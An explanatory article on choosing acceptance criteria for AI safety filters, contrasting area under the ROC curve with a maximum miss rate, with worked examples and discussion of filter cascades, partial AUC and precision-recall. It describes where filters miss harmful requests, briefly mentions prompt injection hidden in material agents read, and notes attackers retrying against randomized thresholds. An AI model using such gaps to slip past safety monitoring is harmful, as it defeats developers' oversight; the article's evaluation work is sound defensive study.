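# Accepting AI safety filters: area under the ROC curve or a maximum miss rate

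## What does it mean to accept a safety filter, and what are the two criteria?

A safety filter is a classifier that an AI developer places between users and a model to catch harmful requests and answers. The filter reads an item (a prompt, an output or a whole conversation) and returns a score, with a higher score meaning the item looks more harmful. The filter flags any item that scores at or above a threshold picked by the developer, and the service then blocks the item, sends it to a second check, or logs it for later review.

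Every filter makes mistakes, so accepting one means deciding that it is good enough to rely on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that the company published with its GPT-6 Astra model, outlines one such decision. An internal report on the safeguards informed a recommendation by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and the leadership judged the safeguards "sufficient" for a public launch. An acceptance criterion is a rule that replaces, or at least limits, this kind of judgement. The developer writes the rule down before testing, and a measured result either meets it or fails it.

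There are two competing rules for accepting a filter. One sets a minimum for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores separate harmful items from benign ones across all thresholds. The other sets a maximum for the miss rate, the share of harmful items that get past the filter at one stated threshold. AUC depends only on the scores, while the miss rate also depends on the threshold and so describes the filter as it actually runs.

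### From a score to an action

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested Jev, a filter that returns the probability that a text is harmful, in front of a small language model. In the simplest arrangement, which has one cut-off, the service blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. In another, it sent prompts below 0.3 straight to the model and blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, which the service released only if Jev scored that answer below 0.5. A harmful prompt that scores 0.6 is therefore blocked in the first arrangement but may get an answer in the second. "The threshold" can refer to any of several numbers, and the miss rate depends on all of them.

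Large developers combine several filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. A linear probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little compute, scores every exchange. When the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier that needs more compute examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the service refuses. The team ran the system on real traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one escalation in 110 would have ended in a refusal.

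Because of that ratio, the stages can have very different thresholds. A false alarm from the probe uses some computing time, whereas one from the full system deprives a user of an answer. In an earlier version of the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the opening threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming (testing in which people or programs search for inputs that the filter misses). They based the final threshold on how much ordinary traffic it would flag, setting it so that the second classifier on its own would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

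OpenAI's filters for GPT-6 Astra follow a similar pattern. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can pause the text before it reaches the user while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast topical classifier identifies conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk responses. Accounts that reach set risk levels may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review.

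A tester can measure each layer of such a stack or the whole stack. OpenAI's system card for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports the share of policy-violating images that the prompt filter caught, the share that the image filter caught, and the share that at least one of them caught. Only the combined figure describes how often the filters would block a user trying to make such an image.

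### Two kinds of error

A harmful case is an item that the filter should flag, and a benign case is one that it should let through. A filter can err by missing a harmful case or by flagging a benign one. Medicine, statistics and machine learning use different names for the rates of these errors, and papers on filters mix those names.

| Term | How to calculate it | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | flagged harmful cases ÷ all harmful cases | recall, sensitivity, true-positive rate, hit rate |
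| Miss rate | missed harmful cases ÷ all harmful cases | false-negative rate, 1 − detection rate |
| False-alarm rate | flagged benign cases ÷ all benign cases | false-positive rate, 1 − specificity |
| Precision | flagged harmful cases ÷ all flagged cases | positive predictive value |
| Prevalence | harmful cases ÷ all cases | base rate |

All of these require knowing which cases are harmful. For medical tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present (*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, 2007). For filters, the reference standard is usually a panel of people or another AI model. To produce OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was used as the label. If the grader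 and the filter both miss the same harmful cases, those cases are never counted as harmful.

Prevalence, the share of prompts that are harmful, affects how many prompts a filter catches, misses and wrongly flags, even though it does not appear in the formulas for the detection, miss and false-alarm rates. For example, if 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, a filter with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 800 harmful prompts, misses 200 and flags 9,990 benign ones. More than nine in ten of its flags are mistakes, even though its false-alarm rate is only 1%.

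Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of all items that the filter classifies correctly. It is also misleading when harmful items are rare. *Evaluating a classifier*, a page of course notes from the Swiss technical university EPFL, gives an example in which 97% of cases are benign, so a classifier that never flags anything is 97% accurate but detects nothing. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes the same point about filters for AI agents. Many correctly passed benign records can keep accuracy high while the filter misses much of the real risk.

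### Ten prompts by hand

Suppose a tester runs a filter on five harmful prompts, which score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five benign prompts, which score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The filter rates one benign prompt (perhaps a toxicology student's question) as more harmful than two of the harmful ones. No threshold separates the two groups, so the tester can only choose which mistakes to accept.

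| Threshold | Harmful prompts missed | Benign prompts flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0% | 40% |

Each row gives an operating point, which is the filter's detection rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term in this sense for filters whose threshold stays fixed while the underlying model changes.

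To draw the ROC curve, the tester starts with a threshold above every score and lowers it step by step, plotting the detection rate (upwards) against the false-alarm rate (to the right). The initials stand for "receiver operating characteristic". As tutorial notes from the University of Bristol explain, the method comes from signal detection theory, where the problem was how well a receiver picks out a signal from noise. With the ten prompts, the curve climbs to a detection rate of 60% before the first false alarm. It reaches 80% after one false alarm and 100% after two. Each benign prompt accounts for a fifth of the width, so the area underneath is

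0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.88.

There is another route to the same number. Pair every harmful prompt with every benign one, which makes 25 pairs, and count the pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score. The prompts at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each beat all five benign prompts. The one at 0.60 beats four, and the one at 0.30 beats three. That is 22 wins out of 25, or 0.88. In general,

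AUC = P(harmful score > benign score) + ½ P(the two scores are equal),

for one harmful and one benign case drawn at random. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful case outscores every benign one, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

The pair count doesn't use a threshold. Halving all ten scores leaves the AUC at 0.88, but a threshold of 0.5 then catches nothing.

### The criteria as rules

The AUC criterion is short: accept the filter if its AUC is at least A.

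Under the miss-rate criterion, the filter is acceptable if, at threshold T, its miss rate is at most m and its false-alarm rate is at most f. The limit on false alarms is necessary because a filter that flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

With A set at 0.85, the ten-prompt filter passes the AUC criterion, and changing T, m or f does not affect its AUC. With T at 0.5 and both m and f at 20%, it also passes the miss-rate criterion, exactly at the limit. With T at 0.75 it fails that criterion, because it misses two in five harmful prompts. If m is lowered to 10% and f stays at 20%, it fails at every threshold, because only thresholds at or below 0.30 bring the miss rate below one in five, and those flag at least two benign prompts.

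Researchers often use a criterion closely related to the miss rate, in which they fix the false-alarm rate and measure the detection rate. *Unsupervised spiking feature learning for event-based pedestrian crossing detection* (2026) argues that this is the relevant quantity for a safety function, because a detector in service runs at one point on its ROC curve. The paper's detector found 71.6% of crossings at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 83.5% at 10%. As with the miss-rate criterion, the tester ends up with a particular threshold, which the detector then uses in service.

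Minimum-AUC rules also exist, but some only select filters for study and do not approve them for use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* analyzes a configuration only if the configuration's AUC before the model update is at least 0.75. This excludes filters that were too weak to be worth studying.

### What the rule must settle before the test

A workable criterion specifies the metric, its limit, the test population, the confidence level, and the action that follows a pass or a failure. If any of these is missing, whoever reads the results can choose it afterwards. For example, a team that has already seen the ten scores can choose a threshold of 0.5 and a miss-rate limit of 20% so that its filter passes. For this reason, the FDA recommends planning a study carefully before taking any measurements.

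A common flaw in acceptance criteria is naming a metric without setting a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published risk policies, quotes a policy under which monitors should detect harmful behaviour with "a high recall rate". Recall is the right quantity to measure, but no result could fail this test because the policy sets no minimum.

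The limit may need a margin. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) borrows the distinction between a tolerance limit and an acceptance limit from JCGM 106, a guide to conformity assessment in measurement. The tolerance limit is the worst performance the user can tolerate. The test applies a stricter acceptance limit, and the gap between the two is a guard band against measurement error. How strict either limit should be for a safety filter depends on harms and costs.

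The test population can matter more than anything else on the list. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper with experiments on filters for AI agents, tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of harmful cases. Llama Guard 3 is a filter from Meta that returns a plain "safe" or "unsafe". On a curated set of violations, it missed 15%, with false alarms at 9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, it missed 46%, with false alarms at 10%. Under a miss-rate limit of 20%, the filter would be accepted on the first set and rejected on the second. The FDA calls the right population the "intended use population" and warns against studies that include only the very healthy and the very sick, because leaving out the difficult middle makes a test look better than it is. A filter trial that compares blatant requests for weapons with requests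 for recipes has the same fault.

Chance also affects the measured miss rate. In the FDA's worked example, a test detects 44 of 51 patients who have a condition, so its detection rate is 86.3% and its miss rate is 13.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 74.3% to 93.2%, so the data are compatible with a miss rate as high as 25.7%, the upper confidence limit. If the maximum were 20%, the measured miss rate would pass but the upper confidence limit would fail, so whoever sets the criterion has to specify which of the two to use.

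An acceptance test can itself be wrong about a filter. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) treats the release of AI models as a decision based on tests that can err. It uses "miss rate" for the probability that an unacceptable model passes a given test, and "false-alarm rate" for the probability that an acceptable one fails. These terms are easy to confuse with a filter's own error rates, but they describe the test's errors in judging a model, while a filter's miss rate describes its errors in judging prompts.

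The test result should determine whether the filter is used. A filter that passes should be used at the threshold and in the setting in which it was tested. If it fails, the developers might retrain it, lower the threshold and test it again on fresh cases, or delay the launch.

### Comparing, accepting and certifying

People use the same metrics for three different jobs, and a number that serves well for one can be nearly useless for another.

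AUC is convenient for an engineer who wants to know which of two training methods gives better scores, because the comparison requires only a ranking and the engineer may not have chosen a threshold yet. The EPFL notes recommend AUC for comparing models but add that it is not enough on its own, because it does not determine which threshold to use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a free filter that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. The document measures performance by the area under a related curve, which plots precision against recall, with values from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These values show which categories the filter handles better, but the document does not give the miss rate of the flags, which a developer would need before blocking whatever the filter flags.

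Accepting a filter is a yes-or-no decision about one system, at one setting, for one use. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, counting both blocks and the model's own refusals. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore missed fewer harmful requests (17.1% against 33.8%) but refused more benign ones (4.7% against 1%). This comparison alone does not show whether either system is good enough, but limits on both error rates would. With misses capped at 20% and false alarms at 5%, Astra passes and Sol fails. Both fail if the cap on false alarms is lowered to 2%.

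Certifying makes a stronger claim. In statistics, it means showing, at a stated confidence, that an error rate is no higher than a limit. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) does this for software that watches gallbladder operations and alerts the surgeon when a safety criterion is not yet visibly met. The alert thresholds had to pass a binomial test on calibration videos, which certified that the rate of false alerts was at most 10%. On separate test videos, one version of the software had false-alert rates of 6.2%, 10.7% and 12.0% for the three criteria. Chance could explain why two of those rates exceed the limit. Even a sound certificate of this type covers only one error rate, and only on cases that resemble the calibration cases. Certifying that an AI service is safe would mean claiming that severe harm will stay rare even when attackers search for inputs that the filter misses.

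## What does the area under the curve tell a tester, and what does it hide?

Counting pairs is one way to reach the AUC. The other way, through the plot, shows what the number averages. The ROC curve sits on a base one unit wide, so the area beneath it equals the curve's average height:

AUC = ∫₀¹ D(f) df,

where D(f) is the detection rate at the threshold that produces a false-alarm rate of f. As the statistician Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, puts it, AUC is the average detection rate if every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

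No developer would choose most of those rates. Half the weight falls on false-alarm rates above 50%, where the service would block most harmless requests. Of the three strips that made up the ten-prompt filter's AUC of 0.88, the largest contributed 0.60 and came from thresholds that flag at least two in five benign prompts. By contrast, Anthropic's team wanted its second classifier to flag only 0.1% of ordinary chats. False-alarm rates up to 0.1% take up a thousandth of the axis, so a filter that went from catching nothing to catching everything in that range, and stayed the same elsewhere, would gain at most 0.001 of AUC. A modest test set could not distinguish that gain from chance.

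### What the average is good for

AUC has real merits. Because it needs no threshold, two researchers with the same scores get the same value.

The AUC also doesn't depend on prevalence. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) shows that the mix of harmful and benign cases has no effect on the shape of the ROC curve, because each axis is a rate within one group. A tester can therefore use a test set that is half harmful, even if only one request in 100,000 is harmful in service, provided that the harmful cases resemble the real ones. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on prevalence either, so this is a reason to prefer AUC to accuracy or precision, but not to a miss-rate limit.

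Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUC unchanged, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers with application of clinical* notes for medical tests. A team can therefore compare a linear probe, whose raw outputs might run from −8 to 12, with a language model that returns probabilities, without calibrating either first.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends AUC for early comparisons of designs that aren't tied to a particular deployment. If nobody knows yet which mistakes will matter most, there is no reason to count some more than others.

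### How little a high AUC guarantees

Suppose a filter's AUC is 0.99 and the developer can tolerate false alarms on 1% of benign requests. What is the smallest share of harmful requests the filter could catch at that setting?

Let D be the detection rate at false-alarm rate f. The ROC curve never falls as it moves to the right, so its height is at most D to the left of f and at most 1 to the right. The area therefore satisfies

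AUC ≤ f·D + (1 − f)·1 = 1 − f(1 − D),

which rearranges to

D ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/f.

An AUC of 0.99 guarantees a detection rate of at least 90% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and at least 50% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. It does not guarantee any detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Suppose a filter scores 100 of 10,000 benign requests above every harmful request and the other 9,900 below every harmful request. The 100 might come from biosecurity staff whose ordinary work looks like an attack. Each harmful request scores above 9,900 of the 10,000 benign ones, so the AUC is 0.99. Yet any threshold that flags fewer than 100 benign requests catches no harmful ones.

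A tester also can't infer much about AUC from a single operating point. Sameni shows that if a filter has detection rate D and false alarm rate f at one threshold, its AUC can lie anywhere between D(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − D). A filter that catches 80% of harmful cases with a 1% false alarm rate could therefore have an AUC anywhere from 0.792 to 0.998, so a tester who requires at least 0.95 might reject a filter that does exactly what its developer needs.

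The guarantee improves if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it keeps getting flatter as it moves to the right. For a filter, this is the condition that a higher score always goes with a higher chance of harm. (The filter above violates it, because its top-scoring requests are all benign.) A concave curve lies entirely beneath its tangent at the point (f, D), and that tangent cuts a triangle off the top-left corner of the plot. If D is at most one half, the smallest possible triangle comes from a line that starts at the origin and reaches full height at f/D. Its area is f/(2D). The area missing from the AUC must be at least as large, so

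D ≥ f / (2(1 − AUC)),

provided that the right-hand side is at most one half. With an AUC of 0.99, the filter must catch at least 50% of harmful cases at 1% false alarms, but only 5% at 0.1%. The worst case is a curve that climbs in a straight line to full detection at a false-alarm rate of 2% and then stays flat.

*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) observes that curves drawn from data are typically not concave, and *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that the curves of machine-learning classifiers quite often dip below the diagonal near one end. In *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis*, Ghosal and Chen (2024) describe the same flaw in medical tests as a hook at extreme specificity. A safety filter has to work in that region, where false alarms are rare.

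A standard remedy is to choose at random between two thresholds. The filter with 100 troublesome benign requests could flag a random tenth of the requests that score above its lower threshold, and would then catch 10% of harmful requests at 0.1% false alarms. In theory this is better than catching none, but an attacker with a nine in ten chance of getting through has good reason to try again.

### If the scores follow a bell curve

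Both bounds describe worst cases. For a more typical picture, statisticians often assume that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution. Let benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let harmful scores have the same spread but a mean of d. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

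where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the threshold sits z standard deviations above the benign mean, the detection rate is

D = Φ(d − z).

A false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to z = 2.33, and 0.1% to z = 3.09. An AUC of 0.99 requires d = 3.29. The detection rate is then Φ(3.29 − 2.33) = Φ(0.96), or 83%, at 1% false alarms, and Φ(3.29 − 3.09) = Φ(0.20), or 58%, at 0.1%.

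| AUC | Concave curve, guaranteed at 1% false alarms | Normal scores at 1% | Concave curve, guaranteed at 0.1% | Normal scores at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% | 30% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 50% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 83% | 5% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 98% | 50% | 90% |

Without concavity, the guarantee at 0.1% false alarms is zero in every row.

Under the normal model, a filter with an AUC of 0.95, which many fields would consider excellent, misses half of the harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and more than three-quarters at 0.1%. Detection also rises unevenly with AUC. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, raising AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 12 percentage points of detection, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 32, though the increase in AUC is less than a fifth as large. A table that rounds AUC to two decimals can therefore hide large differences in detection.

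The bell-curve model is only a guide, because detection at a 0.1% false alarm rate depends on the top 0.1% of benign scores, where a curve that fits most of the data may be badly wrong. The next section covers how far measured filters depart from the model.

### Equal areas, crossing curves

The assumption of equal spread is also doubtful. In medicine, sick patients typically have more variable test results than healthy ones, as *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* notes. Harmful prompts may well behave similarly, since some are blatant and others carefully disguised. If harmful scores have standard deviation σ while benign scores keep a standard deviation of 1, the formulas become

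AUC = Φ(d/√(1 + σ²)) and D = Φ((d − z)/σ).

Two example filters each have an AUC of 0.95. Harmful scores vary twice as much as benign ones in the "wide" filter (σ = 2, d = 3.68) and half as much in the "compact" filter (σ = 0.5, d = 1.84).

| False-alarm rate | Wide filter detects | Compact filter detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 75% | 16% |
| 20% | 92% | 98% |

The two filters have identical AUCs, but their curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Above that rate the compact filter is better, because hardly any of its harmful cases score very low. Below it the wide filter is much better, because its scores for harmful cases extend far above those for benign ones. A developer who blocks whatever gets flagged would want the wide filter, while one building a lightweight first stage that can escalate a fifth of the traffic would want the compact one.

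The compact filter's 0.6% is also below the 1% that a concave curve would guarantee, because its curve is not concave at very low false-alarm rates. At rates under about 0.012%, the filter does worse than flagging requests at random.

The ROC curves of different classifiers usually cross. Hand cites a comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier was best at every false-alarm rate on only one of ten standard datasets. He thinks this happens because developers improve classifiers in small steps, so they mostly compare similar ones, whose curves tend to cross. When they do, the filter with the larger area may be worse over nearly the whole range that matters.

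### Does AUC use a different ruler for each filter?

Hand regarded crossing curves as a familiar problem and argued that AUC has a more serious flaw, in that it measures a classifier's losses incoherently.

His argument starts from costs. Let c be the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.9. With prevalence π, the expected loss at threshold t is

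loss = c · π · (miss rate at t) + (1 − c) · (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate at t).

Each value of c has a best threshold, which is the score at which an item's chance of being benign equals c. With c = 0.9, for example, the developer should flag anything with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. Someone who doesn't know c can average the loss over a range of plausible values, using the best threshold for each.

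Hand showed that AUC corresponds to a filter's loss averaged over thresholds. If the thresholds are distributed like the filter's own scores over all items, the average loss is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), where π is the proportion of harmful items. Each threshold corresponds to a judgement of how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm, but which judgement depends on the filter. Ranking filters by AUC therefore assumes different beliefs about the seriousness of errors for different filters, even though the harm of missing a request for help with a weapon cannot depend on which filter the developer is testing. Hand compared this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and calling the one with the larger number taller. In his example, two stylised ROC curves both have an area of 0.75, but AUC implicitly puts a weight of about 0.7 on the case where the two errors are equally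 serious for one curve, and no weight on that case for the other.

His replacement, the H-measure, fixes in advance the beliefs about how serious misses are relative to false alarms. By default it weights c by the density 6c(1 − c), the Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks where the two errors are equally serious. It then rescales the average loss so that 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Switching from AUC to H can reverse a ranking. On a small set of bank-customer data, one simple model had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, while another had a higher AUC (0.591) but a lower H (0.035).

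The H measure's default weighting suits safety filters poorly because it gives only about 0.03% of its weight to ratios at which a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer worried about rare catastrophes may consider a miss that much worse. Hand advised researchers who have views about the relative severity of the two errors to use their own weighting alongside the default, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) revised the default for data in which one group is much larger than the other. H is also less convenient than AUC in one respect, since it depends on prevalence, as the expected loss does, and AUC does not.

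Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that the user always picks the best threshold for the costs. In practice users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on another. They proposed a different user, who draws the cost ratio evenly from all possible values and, independently, sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen item. On the scale used above, the expected loss is then

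π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/4.

This is again a linear function of AUC, and neither draw relies on cost assumptions specific to one filter. They also showed that H is closely related to an existing measure, the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve, and argued that the Beta(2,2) weighting is no less arbitrary than an even one.

The reply's algebra is right, but it describes an unusual user, one who sets thresholds without regard to costs. This user chooses poor thresholds so often that, if the two groups are the same size, even a filter that ranks every case perfectly has an expected loss of 1/8, half that of a filter with random scores. The reply therefore justifies AUC as a summary of results for this user, but not for a developer who sets a threshold with care.

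Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) later restated the objection to AUC without referring to costs. Once every score is converted into a probability of harm, whether a developer is likely to act at a probability of 0.9 should depend on the problem, yet AUC averages over thresholds using a distribution that changes with the filter. They allowed one exception, for teams that can examine only a fixed share of items, such as the top-scoring conversations that reviewers have time to read. In that case, the threshold on the probability scale should differ between filters. AUC is then coherent, but it treats every share from none to all as equally likely. They considered that seldom if ever appropriate, and a team that knows how many conversations it can read doesn't need the average.

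The two sides agree more about acceptance than their dispute suggests. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that once the threshold is known, the measure should be based on error counts at that threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) match a range of metrics to different ways of choosing thresholds, and advise picking the way that fits what is known about the conditions of use. By the time a filter is up for acceptance, its developer should know the threshold, so there is no need to average over unknown thresholds, whether or not that average is coherent.

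### Measuring only the useful part of the curve

An obvious fix is to measure the area under only the relevant part of the curve. The partial AUC, which McClish proposed in 1989 and Dodd and Pepe developed in 2003, is the area between two chosen false-alarm rates. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average detection rate within the range. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) describes it as preferable to the full AUC wherever false alarms must stay rare, as in medical tests that lead to biopsies.

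The partial area under the curve separates the wide and compact filters, but the result depends heavily on the range of false-alarm rates. From 0 to 1%, the filters' average detection rates are 69% and 7%. From 0 to 10%, they are 83% and 58%, because the gap is smaller above 1%, which makes up nine-tenths of that range. McClish found a similar effect when comparing readings of CT scans made with and without the patient's clinical history. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, the two curves differed significantly at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. A developer who chooses the range after seeing the curves can therefore choose one that favors a particular filter.

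Readers also need to check which scale a paper uses. *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, offers McClish's standardised partial AUC, in which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On that scale, the compact filter's 7% average becomes 0.53 and the wide filter's 69% becomes about 0.84. A reader who mistook 0.84 for a full AUC would misjudge the filter.

Unlike the full AUC, the partial AUC guarantees a minimum detection rate at the highest false-alarm rate in a chosen range. The curve never falls, so the detection rate at that point is at least as high as the average over the range. A rule that demands an average of 80% over false-alarm rates from 0 to 1% therefore guarantees at least 80% detection at 1%, though it guarantees nothing at 0.1%. The rule may also be stricter than necessary, since a filter could catch 85% at 1% and still fail because of its performance at false-alarm rates that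 the developer will never use.

Restricting the area to a range of false-alarm rates treats false alarms and misses unequally, a criticism that *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* attributes to Walter. Testers can also restrict the detection rate. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* defines the area over a band of detection rates and studies a version that limits both rates. With a cap on false alarms and a floor on detection, this version comes close to the miss-rate criterion, but it gives a higher score to a filter with more room inside the limits, while the miss-rate criterion depends only on whether the filter is within them.

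Another repair is to stretch the false-alarm axis. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which tests probes that look for harmful intent in a model's activations, plots false-alarm rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10% and takes the area there. The range from 0.1% to 1% then has the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. On this measure the wide filter averages 75% and the compact one 28%. The paper uses this area instead of detection at one false-alarm rate on the grounds that a single point is often too sensitive to noise. That is a fair argument when comparing research designs, since an average over many thresholds varies less. It is weaker for acceptance, because a filter in service runs at a single point, and if the test set is too small to measure that point, averaging in its neighbours does not supply the missing evidence. A logarithmic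 axis also can't start at zero, and this one leaves out everything below 0.1%, including the 0.05% rate at which Anthropic's full system flagged traffic.

Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, include every false-alarm rate but give higher rates less weight, so that a rate of 5% counts half as much as a rate of zero. They designed this measure for detectors of AI-written text, where a false alarm can mean accusing an honest student of cheating. Only about 13% of the weight falls below a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a filter that has to run at 0.1% could still score well despite performing poorly at that rate.

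### The area under the precision-recall curve

The most popular alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, which OpenAI reports for its free moderation filter. This area averages precision, the share of flags that are correct, over all detection rates.

Precision depends on prevalence:

precision = π·D / (π·D + (1 − π)·f).

In the earlier example, the filter caught 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, but most of its flags were mistakes because only one prompt in a thousand was harmful. On a test set that is half harmful, 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct. A precision-recall area from a test set with many harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to performance on a service where they are rare, and areas from test sets with different proportions of harmful prompts are not comparable.

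Many researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for rare events. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason: when there are very many benign cases, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms, so the ROC area looks deceptively good. The arithmetic is correct and is a good reason to report precision, but it doesn't necessarily justify ranking filters by the area under the precision-recall curve.

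McDermott and colleagues argue that the precision-recall area is not better than AUC when one group is much rarer than the other. They found 424 papers claiming that it is. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only sources that do not make the claim. Their analysis shows that the two areas differ in which mistakes they count most. AUC is one minus the average false-alarm rate, taken over thresholds set at the scores of the harmful cases. The precision-recall area uses the same average but divides each false-alarm rate by the share of all items scoring above that threshold. Few items score above a high threshold, so the precision-recall area gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

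Among the ten prompts, a benign one at 0.70 sits just above a harmful one at 0.60, and another benign one at 0.40 sits just above a harmful one at 0.30. Swapping the scores in either pair raises AUC from 0.88 to 0.92. The precision-recall area, calculated by averaging the precision at each harmful prompt, rises from 0.90 to 0.94 if the tester swaps the upper pair and to 0.93 if the tester swaps the lower pair. Neither swap changes any decision at a threshold of 0.5.

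This emphasis on the top of the ranking can disadvantage rare types of harm. McDermott and colleagues prove that if one subgroup has a low enough share of positive cases and its scores are well calibrated, the correction that most improves the precision-recall area is almost always in the other subgroup. In simulations with shares of 5% and 1%, selecting models by this area favoured the group with the higher share, and in one set-up it worsened the ranking within the other group. Evidence from four real datasets was mixed where the groups had similar shares, and clearer where the shares differed more. None of the experiments involved safety filters. If the result carries over, a team that tunes one filter for both harassment and bioweapons could raise its score mostly by getting better at detecting harassment.

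They advise using AUC when misses do serious harm, as in early cancer screening, and the precision-recall area when false alarms do serious harm and fairness between groups is not a concern. The advice about misses assumes that a developer who fears them will set a low threshold, so that the mistakes that matter are near the bottom of the ranking. This assumption fits the first stage of a filter cascade reasonably well, since that stage can escalate several percent of traffic. It fails at the stage that blocks users, where a miss may do great harm but the threshold has to be high anyway because millions of benign requests pass through. AUC gives almost no weight to performance at such high thresholds.

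## Do the two criteria disagree on real filters?

The two criteria often disagree. Several filters with AUCs above 0.9 miss most harmful cases at false-alarm rates a developer could accept, and one filter's miss rate more than doubled while its AUC barely changed. Privacy researchers met this problem earlier, and AI safety researchers adopted their solution of reporting the detection rate at a low, fixed false-alarm rate.

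### A lesson from privacy research

A membership inference attack estimates whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Like a filter, it returns a score and needs a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that many earlier papers judged these attacks by accuracy or AUC. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anybody's privacy.

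They found a similar problem in a real attack, which relies on models tending to make smaller errors on their own training data. Tested on an image classifier, the attack guessed correctly 60% of the time whether an image was in the training data. Yet of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training images, only 48% were. It identified no training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20%. It was only good at recognising images that the model had not trained on. Even so, its AUC was higher than that of the imaginary attack that exposes 0.1% of people with certainty.

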